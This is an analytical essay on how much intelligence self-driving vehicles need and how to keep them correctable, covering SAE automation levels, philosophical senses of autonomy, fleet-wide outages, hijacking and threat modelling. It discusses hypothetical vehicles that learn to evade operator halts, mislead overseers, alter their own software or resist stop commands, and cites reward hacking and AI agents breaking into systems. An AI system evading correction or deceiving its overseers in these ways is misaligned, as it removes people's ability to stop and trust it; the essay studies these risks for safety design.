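# How much intelligence a self-driving vehicle needs, and how to keep it from being dangerously autonomous

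## What makes a vehicle autonomous, and what going rogue would mean

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can be driven by hardware and software, which engineers call an automated driving system, while no person steers, brakes or watches the road. The system has to notice a cyclist, estimate where the cyclist will go and choose a path around them. It has to do this many times in a trip, and well enough that people can ride in the vehicle and walk in front of it. It does not appear to need the ability to choose its own destination, rewrite its own software or keep driving after its operator has told it to stop. Designers have to provide the driving abilities without these others, which is difficult partly because people use the word "autonomous" for both.

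### The driving task, the levels and the fallback

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, and from its document J3016. The 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task has six parts:

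- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

The definition leaves out what SAE International calls the strategic functions, which are decisions about whether, when and where to travel. A passenger or dispatcher makes those decisions, so a vehicle can perform the entire driving task defined in J3016 without setting any goals of its own.

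J3016 then sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Name (2021) | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing sustained; warnings and momentary emergency braking do not count | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steering and speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when needed |
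| 3 | Conditional automation | The whole task, under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | High automation | The whole task under defined conditions, including the response to failures | Need not drive to keep the risk down |
| 5 | Full automation | The whole task, wherever a human could drive | Need not drive |

The September revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) reworded the short descriptors of the levels to make the differences clearer, and warns that the descriptors are not the definitions. In both editions, the level belongs to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. The level describes a designed role regardless of what people actually do, so someone who ignores the road while cruise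 control holds the speed is still the driver.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, puts the important break between Levels 2 and 3, where the main responsibility for watching the road passes from the person to the system. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters at least as much for keeping a vehicle correctable, because from Level 4 on nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over.

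The "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the developer designed the system. *What is operational design domain*, a note from the trucking-market research firm ACT Research, gives J3016's definition as the specific conditions under which a system "is designed to function". SAE International's own examples include a geofenced city centre and dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway.

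Sooner or later a vehicle leaves its domain or something on it breaks. At Level 3 the system prompts a person to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. At Levels 4 and 5 it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault, the vehicle may stop in its lane or pull out of traffic first. In one example from J3016, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. J3016 also describes a last resort if the automated driving system itself is incapacitated, in which a separate function of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop along its path.

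### One left turn

An unprotected left turn shows how the parts fit together. In a country that drives on the right, a Level 4 taxi is waiting at a green light to turn left. There is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic isn't stopped.

Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Suppose the list contains a van 60 metres away approaching at 14 metres per second, a motorcycle half hidden behind the van, and a pedestrian at the kerb of the side street. Prediction software then assigns probabilities to several possible futures for each of them. The van will very likely go straight on. The pedestrian may step onto the crossing in the next few seconds or may be waiting for a friend.

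Planning software compares candidate paths, such as going now, creeping forward or staying put, and scores each for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. The van will reach the junction in a little over four seconds. If the taxi needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lane, going now scores badly and the taxi waits. An eight-second gap opens after the van and the motorcycle have passed, but by then the pedestrian is probably on the crossing. If the taxi set off, it would have to stop across the oncoming lane, so it waits again. When the lane and the crossing are both clear, control software converts the best-scoring path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole loop repeats many times a second, so the system can abandon the turn if a second motorcycle appears that it didn't predict.

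Some developers keep these steps in separate pieces of software. Others give most of the work to a driving model, a learned component that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. In either design, the reason for turning left comes from outside the software. The passenger chose the destination, and the engineers and training data determined what counts as a good path.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

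In its everyday sense, "autonomous" means that the vehicle drives without a human. Chesterman contrasts autonomous operation, in which the vehicle can make decisions without a driver's input, with automated functions like cruise control that a driver supervises. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler calls this a milder kind of autonomy, in which people cede control to a system within its domain of operation. He points out that this autonomy brings safety risks but can't simply be removed, because a car that must consult a human before it classifies or acts defeats the purpose of building it. SAE International lists both "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms.

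Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean the capacity to choose one's own ends. Wheeler starts from Margaret Boden's view that autonomy comes in degrees, on three scales: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the agent instead of coming from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. A car with learned perception has some autonomy on the first scale, though less than it might seem if engineers do all the training before release. It has little on the second, and none on the third unless it can alter its own software. Wheeler thinks that even high scores on all three would fall short of full autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent must also form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience.

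Another sense of autonomy, and the one that matters most for safety, is the ability to escape correction, which means carrying on when the responsible people try to stop, override or alter the system. A machine could have this ability without having any goals of its own, or could choose its own goals and still be easy for anyone to switch off. Refusing human control can sometimes be justified. J3016 allows designers of a Level 4 or 5 system to prevent an occupant from taking over during a failure, because a sudden takeover may itself cause a crash. The designers choose this lockout in advance, and the organisation that dispatches the vehicle can still disengage the system.

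A road vehicle goes rogue when it pursues goals its operators did not set, or acts to prevent them from stopping or correcting it. A car that misses a stop command because its radio has failed is dangerous, but it has not gone rogue.

### Harris: a truly autonomous car could not be owned

In *Who Owns My Autonomous Vehicle?* (2018), the philosopher John Harris asks what would follow if a car were autonomous in the demanding sense.

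1. Autonomy is self-government and involves real choices. Present vehicles make none, so they are at most "would-be" autonomous.
2. A vehicle that did make real choices would be more dangerous than one that did not. It might develop "ideas above their station", as Harris says of such machines, and those ideas could limit or challenge the legitimacy of the measures meant to manage it.
3. A vehicle that made real choices would be accountable for them.
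4. Such a vehicle could not be anyone's property. Harris's notes refer to the British act of 1833 that abolished slavery, and he prefers to speak of "fundamental rights" because "human rights" builds in a bias towards one species.
5. What nobody can own, nobody can profitably sell.

If this is right, manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a moral one to build cars that make no real choices. The first premise fits the left turn above, in which software ranked paths by a score that people had set. Wheeler reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that today's car is not an agent anyone can sensibly blame, so responsibility has to fall on the company, the engineers or the safety driver. The second premise concerns moral standing rather than recklessness. If a car had moral standing, an off-switch would raise an ethical question as well as a technical one.

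The later steps are weaker. If Boden is right that autonomy comes in degrees, there may be no clear point at which a car stops being property, and a firm could keep selling vehicles close to wherever that point lies. The fifth premise also does not account for taxi companies, which make money from drivers they do not own. A company might be able to employ a car with rights even if it could not sell one, although it is hard to see why it would want to.

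A more serious difficulty is that Harris ties the added danger to genuine choice, but a system may not need genuine choice to resist correction in harmful ways. The argument therefore offers limited reassurance. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes that a system can become autonomous while pursuing goals that humans gave it, because it has to form subgoals to reach them. Keeping control of its surroundings is a subgoal that helps with many goals.

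A vehicle can become harder to correct without being superintelligent. Suppose a developer trains a driving model to complete as many trips as possible, and remote operators sometimes halt a vehicle during training when they see a fault. Each halt means one fewer completed trip. If some driving habit makes halts rarer, such as keeping to streets where the operators' video link is poor, training will strengthen that habit. The vehicle then becomes harder to correct, although neither it nor anyone else chose this in Harris's sense. This can happen only if the training score penalises being stopped, the vehicle's behaviour can influence whether it is stopped, and training contains enough such cases for the pattern to take hold.

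This is hypothetical. Bengio is concerned with systems far more capable than a car, and a planner that outputs only a path and a speed has few ways to interfere with its operators. Still, the objection seems to refute any reading of Harris on which cars without a will are safe from this kind of failure. It does not challenge his claims about ownership and accountability. For engineers, it replaces the question of whether the car really chooses, which nobody knows how to test, with two they can investigate: what training rewarded and what the vehicle can affect.

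### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), describes artificial general intelligence as combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability to new tasks), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre argues that only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and that this combination would let machines replace people wholesale instead of assisting them. The three properties offer a way to describe how far a given system is from the kind that worries people most.

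Each property makes the others riskier. A narrow system may produce surprising results, but its scope is predictable. A chess program may play moves that no one foresaw, but it only plays chess. Aguirre says the range of things a general-purpose system can do is itself hard to predict. Autonomy then removes the person who might have caught an unexpected action before it took effect, and intelligence makes the action more likely to work. A later chapter of Keep the Future Human, *Engineering the future*, ranks systems by how many of the properties they have. Systems with one are the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and managing them takes major effort. The chapter argues that nobody should build systems with all three at full strength.

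A Level 4 taxi is fairly autonomous because no person approves its manoeuvres, but it decides only how to make a trip, not which trip to make. It has considerable intelligence for driving, which is a hard task, and almost none for anything else. Its operational design domain deliberately keeps its generality low. That puts the taxi somewhere between the first group and the second. A Level 2 car has much the same kind of competence but less autonomy, because a driver is supposed to supervise it.

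The placement is a judgement, because Aguirre gives no units for the three scales. The scales also don't measure road safety. A two-tonne vehicle with very little of any of the three properties can still kill a person, and the Level 2 car may be the more dangerous of the two if its driver stops paying attention.

### What one car could do, and whether any has gone rogue

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, perhaps endangering whole societies or the species. A single car driven into a crowd might kill dozens of people, which would be horrifying but many orders of magnitude below Bengio's threshold. A fault in software shared by a whole fleet could do more harm, but even that does not obviously threaten a large fraction of humanity. At this smaller scale, it is still useful to judge a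 system as Bengio does, by what it could do, without requiring malice or will.

There appears to be no record of a road vehicle pursuing goals of its own. The best-known fatal case had other causes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle travelling at 40 miles per hour struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman, citing the preliminary federal report, writes that the software detected her but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle whose path it could not predict with confidence. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled that braking to avoid erratic behaviour. The system also had no means of alerting the safety driver, who, according to the police, had most likely been streaming a television programme. Chesterman notes that the driver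 treated the car, in theory a Level 2 vehicle, as though it were Level 3.

No machine in that sequence had goals of its own or resisted being stopped. Wheeler concludes from the crash, and from experiments in which changing a few pixels made a network stop recognising pictures of cars, that learned systems sometimes categorise things differently from people. This mismatch is reason enough to worry about present vehicles, and it will probably cause far more deaths than rogue behaviour.

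The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a system with a narrow task and almost no means of affecting its operators would have a clean record whatever its training had rewarded. Some developers now adapt general-purpose language models to drive, creating what are called vision-language-action models. Aguirre points out that GPT-4, which its makers trained to generate text, acquired many abilities that they had neither intended nor predicted. A car built on a model of that kind could also have unintended abilities that driving does not require, and the fact that its builders had trained it to drive would not be enough to rule them out.

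## Listing the capabilities that would make a vehicle dangerous

Before engineers can rule out an unintended ability, they have to write down which abilities worry them and why. Security engineers call this list a threat model. A useful entry names a capability, the channel through which it acts, and the worst effect it could plausibly have. For example, an entry might say that a stranger could send a stop command over the cellular link and halt every taxi in the city at rush hour. Unlike "the car might get hacked," that entry is specific enough to act on. Engineers could remove the command, restrict the link, or make sure that a mass halt leaves the roads passable.

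The worst effect is the hardest part to fill in. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, suggest imagining that a human adversary has taken control of the component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The answer still depends on how many backups one assumes will fail. One person might decide that the worst effect of a failed cooling controller at a nuclear plant is a lost day of production, and another that it is a meltdown that harms millions. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the worst effect of a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar machine that had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Since even careful people can underestimate the harm a vacuum cleaner could do, engineers should probably lean towards pessimism when estimating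 the worst effect of a car.

### Five routes to harm

A vehicle can cause harm by driving poorly, following a badly specified objective, obeying an outsider, pursuing its own goals, or sharing a fault with the rest of its fleet. These causes can overlap, but fixing one may not fix another. For example, better training might correct poor driving but still let an attacker take control with a stolen password.

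Poor driving is the best documented of these, and the danger comes from too little ability rather than too much. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum), the automation researcher Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, describes two crashes involving Cruise's self-driving taxis. In June 2022, a taxi began a left turn on a workable path, then braked and stopped in the middle of the junction because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The car hit the taxi, injuring passengers in both. In March 2023, another Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct lidar data.

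Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, despite this experience, its cars kept meeting situations for which they had no scripted response. A car that drives poorly does harm through its steering and brakes, and the worst plausible result of one car's mistake is several deaths.

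A vehicle with a badly specified objective may drive competently but pursue the wrong result. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a program trained to maximise its score in a video game. In 2018 it found a bug that let it keep raising its score without advancing further in the game. The hypothetical driving model that learns to favour streets with a poor video link would fail in the same way.

Other people can also exploit a vehicle's objective. In Route Fifty's *AI for self-driving cars doesn't account for crime*, the ethicist Veljko Dubljević argues that a rule of harming the fewest people ignores malicious intent. Five attackers in a car could use an empty autonomous vehicle to kill a pedestrian, because they could count on it to swerve away from them. This scenario is far-fetched, but a milder one is easier to believe. Anyone who knows that a self-driving taxi always stops for a person in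 the road can trap it by standing there. Dubljević wants software to consider whether the people involved have good or bad intentions, which would require much more social understanding than driving seems to.

An outsider who takes control of a vehicle can do harm with it, even if it drives well and has a sensible objective. In July 2015, as PBS reported, two security researchers demonstrated that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, none of which could drive itself. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had no complaints, crashes or injuries on record when it opened its file, the *ODI Resume* (2015). According to that file, the cellular provider closed the long-range access on 22 July, the day before the company submitted its recall report. Repairing the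 software took much longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about three-quarters of the vehicles had been remedied by April 2016, and 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 by July 2017. The outsider could also be an AI agent. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Few recorded AI failures resemble a vehicle pursuing its own goals. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight, but the AI itself could be considered malicious in only two. One was a video-game opponent that used a bug to overpower human players, and the other was a group of bots that kept countering one another's edits on Wikipedia. People had supplied the goals in both cases. The count dates from 2021, so it is weak evidence about current systems. In the worst plausible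 case, a vehicle pursuing its own goals could do whatever an outsider could do with the same controls.

A fault shared by many vehicles can multiply any of these harms. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo's fleet was recalled in June 2026 after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The recall had to cover thousands of cars because they might repeat the mistake that only a few had made.

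### When a whole fleet stops

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu came to a halt in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) says police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) also mentions minor collisions.

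The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not commented on the cause four weeks later. Industry analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop" in each vehicle. If they are right, which nobody has confirmed, the safety response caused much of the disruption. Stopping is often sensible when one car has a problem, but it can be a bad rule when it stops a hundred cars on fast roads.

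The shared fault can be outside the vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) relays Waymo's explanation that a spike in these requests delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

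Shared faults need their own entry because they can disable many vehicles at once. Suppose an operator has 3,000 vehicles, each with a connector that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. The vehicles also share software that has a one-in-a-million chance per day of disabling the entire fleet. The expected number of vehicle failures per day is 3,000 × 0.000001 = 0.003 in both cases, but connector failures would almost always affect only one vehicle at a time.

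| | Independent connector faults | Shared software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected vehicle failures per day | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Average time between events | About 11 months | About 2,700 years |
| Vehicles disabled in an event | Almost always 1 | 3,000 |
| Chance that all 3,000 fail on a given day | 1 in 10^18,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Variance of daily failures | About 0.003 | About 9 |

Only the software fault could realistically disable all 3,000 vehicles at once. Harm probably grows faster than the number of stopped cars, so an operator would be wrong to rank the two faults equally just because their expected failures are equal. Other drivers can go around one stopped taxi, but thousands could hold up ambulances and the tow trucks sent to clear them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking the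 way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

An operator can also learn about the connector fault sooner than the software fault. The connectors get about 1.1 million vehicle-days of testing per year across the fleet, so the operator should expect to see roughly one failure in the first year. The shared software gets only one fleet-day of testing per day, so even decades without a failure would not establish a rate of one in a million. That rate also seems too low for real fleets, since the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages, at two different operators, came just over three months apart.

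### Six capabilities, and whether driving needs them

The routes describe how harm comes about, but an engineer also needs to know which abilities to look for in a particular vehicle. These six abilities are the most relevant to losing control of a vehicle.

| Capability | Channel | Worst plausible effect | Does driving need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning beyond the trip | Choice of routes, parking and charging | The vehicle arranges its movements so that people interrupt it less | No |
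| Open-ended network or tool use | Cellular link and outside services | An intruder gains the controls, or the vehicle disrupts systems beyond the road | No, a few fixed connections are enough |
| Changing its own software | Update system and stored models | The vehicle removes its own limits | No, the operator can change it |
| Misleading its overseers | Logs, status reports and requests for help | Staff leave a dangerous fleet on the road | No |
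| Acting against a stop command | Steering, motors and brakes | The vehicle keeps going towards people after staff have seen the danger | No, but it needs some choice of where to stop |
| Coordinating with other vehicles | Radio links and fleet servers | Many vehicles block roads or evade control together | Partly |

Planning beyond the current trip is easy to separate from driving. A taxi plans seconds ahead to choose a manoeuvre and perhaps an hour ahead to choose a route. A dispatcher's scheduling software can decide where it will charge tonight. If the driving model's training score ends with the trip, the score doesn't reward the model for staying out of the repair shop next week.

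Network access is less clear-cut, because losing a connection can cause trouble. Cummings describes a driver who became trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote-operations centre. A vehicle may therefore need links for remote help, maps and updates, but it does not need to browse the web, send messages to strangers or run programs it finds online. Restricting access matters more for vehicles that use vision-language-action models. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that the language model inside such a system brings its weaknesses, including susceptibility to malicious instructions in its input. Instructions that might make a chatbot produce harmful text may make a vehicle move in a way that nobody can undo.

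The case against letting a vehicle change its own software is strong, but the restriction can slow its adaptation to new conditions. Cummings points out that developers must keep updating driving models to reflect new types of vehicles, construction zones and traffic patterns. A car that learned on the road might adapt to an unfamiliar bus sooner than one that waited for its manufacturer. But its software would no longer be the version the manufacturer tested, and each of 3,000 cars could change differently. The operator can instead retrain the model outside the vehicle and distribute one version, with some delay.

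No driving manoeuvre requires misleading the people in charge. Deliberate deception would take considerable ability, and Williams and Yampolskiy include hiding goals only at the highest level of their goal scale. But false reports can also be unintentional. In Wuhan, one stranded passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, and nobody came. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a system that reports only a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information. Driving models that explain their actions in words therefore call for caution, since a fluent explanation may be wrong. The threat model should include false reports whatever their cause.

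Stopping immediately on command can be dangerous. A taxi that receives the command on a railway crossing should clear the crossing first, and the passengers on Wuhan's ring road would have been better off on a hard shoulder. A vehicle therefore needs some discretion over where and how to stop, but it does not need to decide whether to stop, and designers can withhold that decision from it.

Coordination is the hardest of the six capabilities to classify. Cars already coordinate through indicators and right-of-way rules, without exchanging messages. After the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. This is a good argument for instructions that take the whole fleet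 into account, but a central dispatcher could issue them without the vehicles having to negotiate a joint plan. Central dispatch creates a shared point of failure, so the operator has to weigh one risk against the other.

### Scoring a robotaxi

Williams and Yampolskiy offer three scales, each running from 0 to 3, that can help show how close a given vehicle is to having these capabilities. They do not score a road vehicle, so the last column applies their definitions to a typical Level 4 taxi. Those scores are open to argument.

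| Scale | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Little or none | Limited, well-understood optimisation | Has goals and interacts repeatedly with an environment | Acts independently on intrinsic motivation | 2 |
| Goal complexity | No goal-seeking | Basic goal-seeking, such as numerical optimisation | Seeks subgoals and can exploit flaws in its reward | Pursues self-improvement and can hide its goals | 1 or 2 |
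| Escape potential | None | May meet its goal in unexpected, undesirable ways | Intentionally tries to hack its environment | Can and will break through most security | 1 |

The autonomy score is 2 because the taxi observes the road, acts, and observes the result many times a second. Its goal complexity is level 1 if a planner picks the path that scores best under a fixed formula, or level 2 if the driving model learned by trial and error for a reward (reinforcement learning). For escape potential, level 1 covers a model that finds a technically successful but unwanted way to complete trips. Nothing suggests that current taxis try to hack anything.

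If a system reaches level 2 on any scale, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend the standard cybersecurity measures one would use against a weak human adversary, safety education for staff, and an ethics board. By that rule, a robotaxi company should protect its fleet servers from its own driving model as well as from outside attackers.

The scales are rough, however. Williams and Yampolskiy give a Roomba vacuum cleaner 0 throughout, although it too senses and acts repeatedly. Scored the same way, a taxi with a simple planner might get less than 2, and the recommendation would not apply to it. Scores also depend on what people know at the time. Williams and Yampolskiy give HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an escape potential of 2 in hindsight but 0 before the accident, when its engineers considered it perfectly safe. An operator should therefore repeat the scoring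 whenever it replaces the driving model or gives it new connections. Like Aguirre's three properties, the scales leave out weight and speed. Williams and Yampolskiy assess possible damage separately, and recommend safeguards for even a very simple controller if it can do serious harm.

### Would a fleet of simple cars be just as dangerous?

That recommendation leads to a strong objection to worrying about on-board intelligence at all. An outsider, human or AI, who took control of many simple cars could do as much harm as an intelligent fleet acting on its own. If so, what the software is allowed to control, and who can access it, may matter more than how intelligent it is.

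The best quantitative support comes from *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019), which models what would happen if many connected cars suddenly stopped in Manhattan. The cars need no intelligence, because they only stand still. Stopped cars block a street when they happen to line up across all its lanes. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network breaks into disconnected pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations falls sharply. That density is roughly 10% of what the streets can hold, or 30% of the vehicles present in intermediate traffic.

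Each of the four largest manufacturers accounted for around a tenth of registered vehicles. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disabling one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of causing city-wide disruption, and disabling two manufacturers' cars more than 95%. Dividing the cars among 20 separate networks would reduce the chance to below 10% if an intruder compromised only one network.

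Manhattan's grid as a whole stays connected with fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, but local effects can still be severe. In one simulated case, 2,500 cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The 3,000-vehicle fleet in the earlier example would slightly exceed this number if it were all in Manhattan. Real fleets are more spread out. Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 cars averages fewer than 270 for each of its 15 cities, although the actual distribution is surely uneven. On these figures, a robotaxi fleet could jam a neighbourhood if its operator lost control of it, while a large manufacturer's ordinary cars could jam a city. The estimates come from simulations with randomly placed cars, and Vivek and colleagues had no comparable attack to check them against.

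The objection is right about the maximum harm, which depends mainly on how many vehicles one command can reach and what it can make them do. Williams and Yampolskiy's imagined adversary could control the same brakes and motors in a simple car as in a more intelligent one. Even a driving model with no abilities beyond those needed for driving could make a hijacking worse, because stopping a thousand cars takes no skill, but driving them somewhere takes skill that a robotaxi already has.

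A vehicle's intelligence still affects whether harm requires an outsider and how long the harm lasts. A simple car does nothing harmful on purpose unless someone with a motive takes control of it. In the Jeep case, the cellular provider closed the connection, and owners and dealers installed new software. This remedy worked partly because the cars could not resist it. A vehicle that could reopen a connection, undo an update or falsely report a successful repair would be much harder to recover. Operators should therefore first restrict who and what can command the fleet. They should then remove surplus abilities, starting with those that could prevent the recovery of a compromised vehicle: changing its own software, misleading its overseers and acting against a stop command.

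## Working out how much intelligence driving needs

Operators can't remove a vehicle's surplus abilities until they know which abilities driving requires. To work this out, engineers have to start with the operational design domain, determine what the vehicle must do correctly there, and then look for the least intelligent system that can do it. They can't learn the requirements by watching a finished car, because a car that drives well may also have abilities it never uses on the road.

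### From a stretch of road to a list of abilities

*Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022), a survey of driving simulation, divides the software's work into sensing, planning and acting. These categories are too broad for deriving requirements, since "planning" covers both staying in a lane and getting past a street fight. A more useful unit is a competence, meaning something the vehicle has to get right in a specific situation, such as staying stopped for a school bus until its stop arm folds back.

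For each competence, engineers can ask which of these would be enough to supply it:

- a narrower operational design domain, so that the situation doesn't arise
- a fixed rule
- better sensing
- better prediction of what other road users will do
- remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle or gives it permission without steering it
- broad understanding, meaning the ability to make sense of a situation that nobody anticipated

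The order runs roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Staff at a test track can confirm that a car obeys a fixed rule, but they can't list everything a broadly intelligent model might do in a situation they never thought of. It therefore makes sense to turn to broad understanding last. The examples below are illustrative, and a different domain could change any of them.

| Competence | What could supply it | Where that runs out |
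|---|---|---|
| Noticing a pedestrian at night | Better sensing | People hidden behind other things |
| Judging whether an oncoming car will turn | Better prediction | Drivers who behave erratically |
| Crossing a junction whose signals have failed | A fixed rule, such as treating it as a four-way stop | Other drivers who don't take turns |
| Obeying a police officer's hand signals | Remote assistance | A dead network, or many cars needing help at once |
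| Driving on ice | A narrower domain that excludes it | Ice that forms during the trip |
| Getting past a landslide or an unannounced parade | Broad understanding, or stopping until help comes | Places where stopping is dangerous |

Response time also limits remote assistance. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels 140 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer. A remote worker can help a car that has already stopped safely in front of a closed street, but can't respond in time to a child who runs into the road. However many remote workers are available, the vehicle must handle anything that can't wait for an answer. It must also recognise when a situation is beyond it, because otherwise it won't ask for help.

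Engineers can check whether a car needs an ability by imagining the car without it and seeing whether anything else covers the gap. In a mapped city, for example, a car can get speed limits from the map, so it might manage without reading most signs. But temporary signs at roadworks aren't on the map, so the car must recognise them, receive frequent updates from the road authority, or avoid roadworks altogether. None of these options requires a general ability to read. The amount of intelligence driving requires depends on the domain and on how much risk people will accept.

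### Does driving anywhere require general intelligence?

The wider the domain, the harder it is to drive with only rules and good sensors. Some people think a Level 5 vehicle, which has to drive wherever a person could, needs at least human-level general intelligence.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used driving as a reality check on predictions about artificial general intelligence. A machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car, so driverless cars can't arrive later than such a machine. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. If Urmson was right, Brooks argued, general intelligence was at least that far away, and probably much further, since he considered driving "a very low bound".

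The argument depends heavily on Urmson's figure, which is not a clean measure of difficulty. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, then decades of phasing in. Replacing the world's cars would take decades even if perfect software existed today. Brooks replied that the early deployments would not be Level 5. He expected them in limited areas where a confused vehicle could just stop. When he wrote, every trial he knew of had a safety person on board. That observation is out of date now that Waymo has spread to 15 cities, although its taxis still drive in limited areas, as he expected.

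Even if general intelligence would be enough for driving, driving may not require it. A machine with general intelligence could presumably play chess, yet chess programs beat everyone without it. When a reader took Brooks to mean that cars were waiting for general intelligence, he denied having said so. He was "not so sure" whether Level 5 would require it.

*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues more directly that a car that only follows rules will do much worse than a person in strange or hostile situations. Its examples include people boxing the car in and forcing it off the road, throwing paint at its sensors, or posing as road workers to steal its cargo, as well as sinkholes, landslides and eroded road edges. Chakra argues that even on ordinary roads, automated vehicles may track dozens of objects at once but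 lack the human ability to understand a scene and apply that understanding to a new one.

One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that people handle these situations especially well, and asked what anyone would do if someone stood in front of their car to delay them. The same commenter suggested programming cars to follow the rules drivers actually follow rather than the written ones. Another observed that a car only has to make the kind of decisions people make in a few seconds, so it doesn't need many of the abilities of general intelligence.

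Driving decisions take seconds, so a car doesn't need to make week-long plans or have the patience to write a novel. But it may still need to know a great deal, because a quick decision can draw on years of learning. A driver may recognise a fake road worker in a second because she has spent 30 years learning how road crews dress and how thieves behave. The argument that people fail too is weaker for a fleet than for a single car, because a trick that works on one robotaxi will probably work on thousands, while human drivers may not all fall for the same trick.

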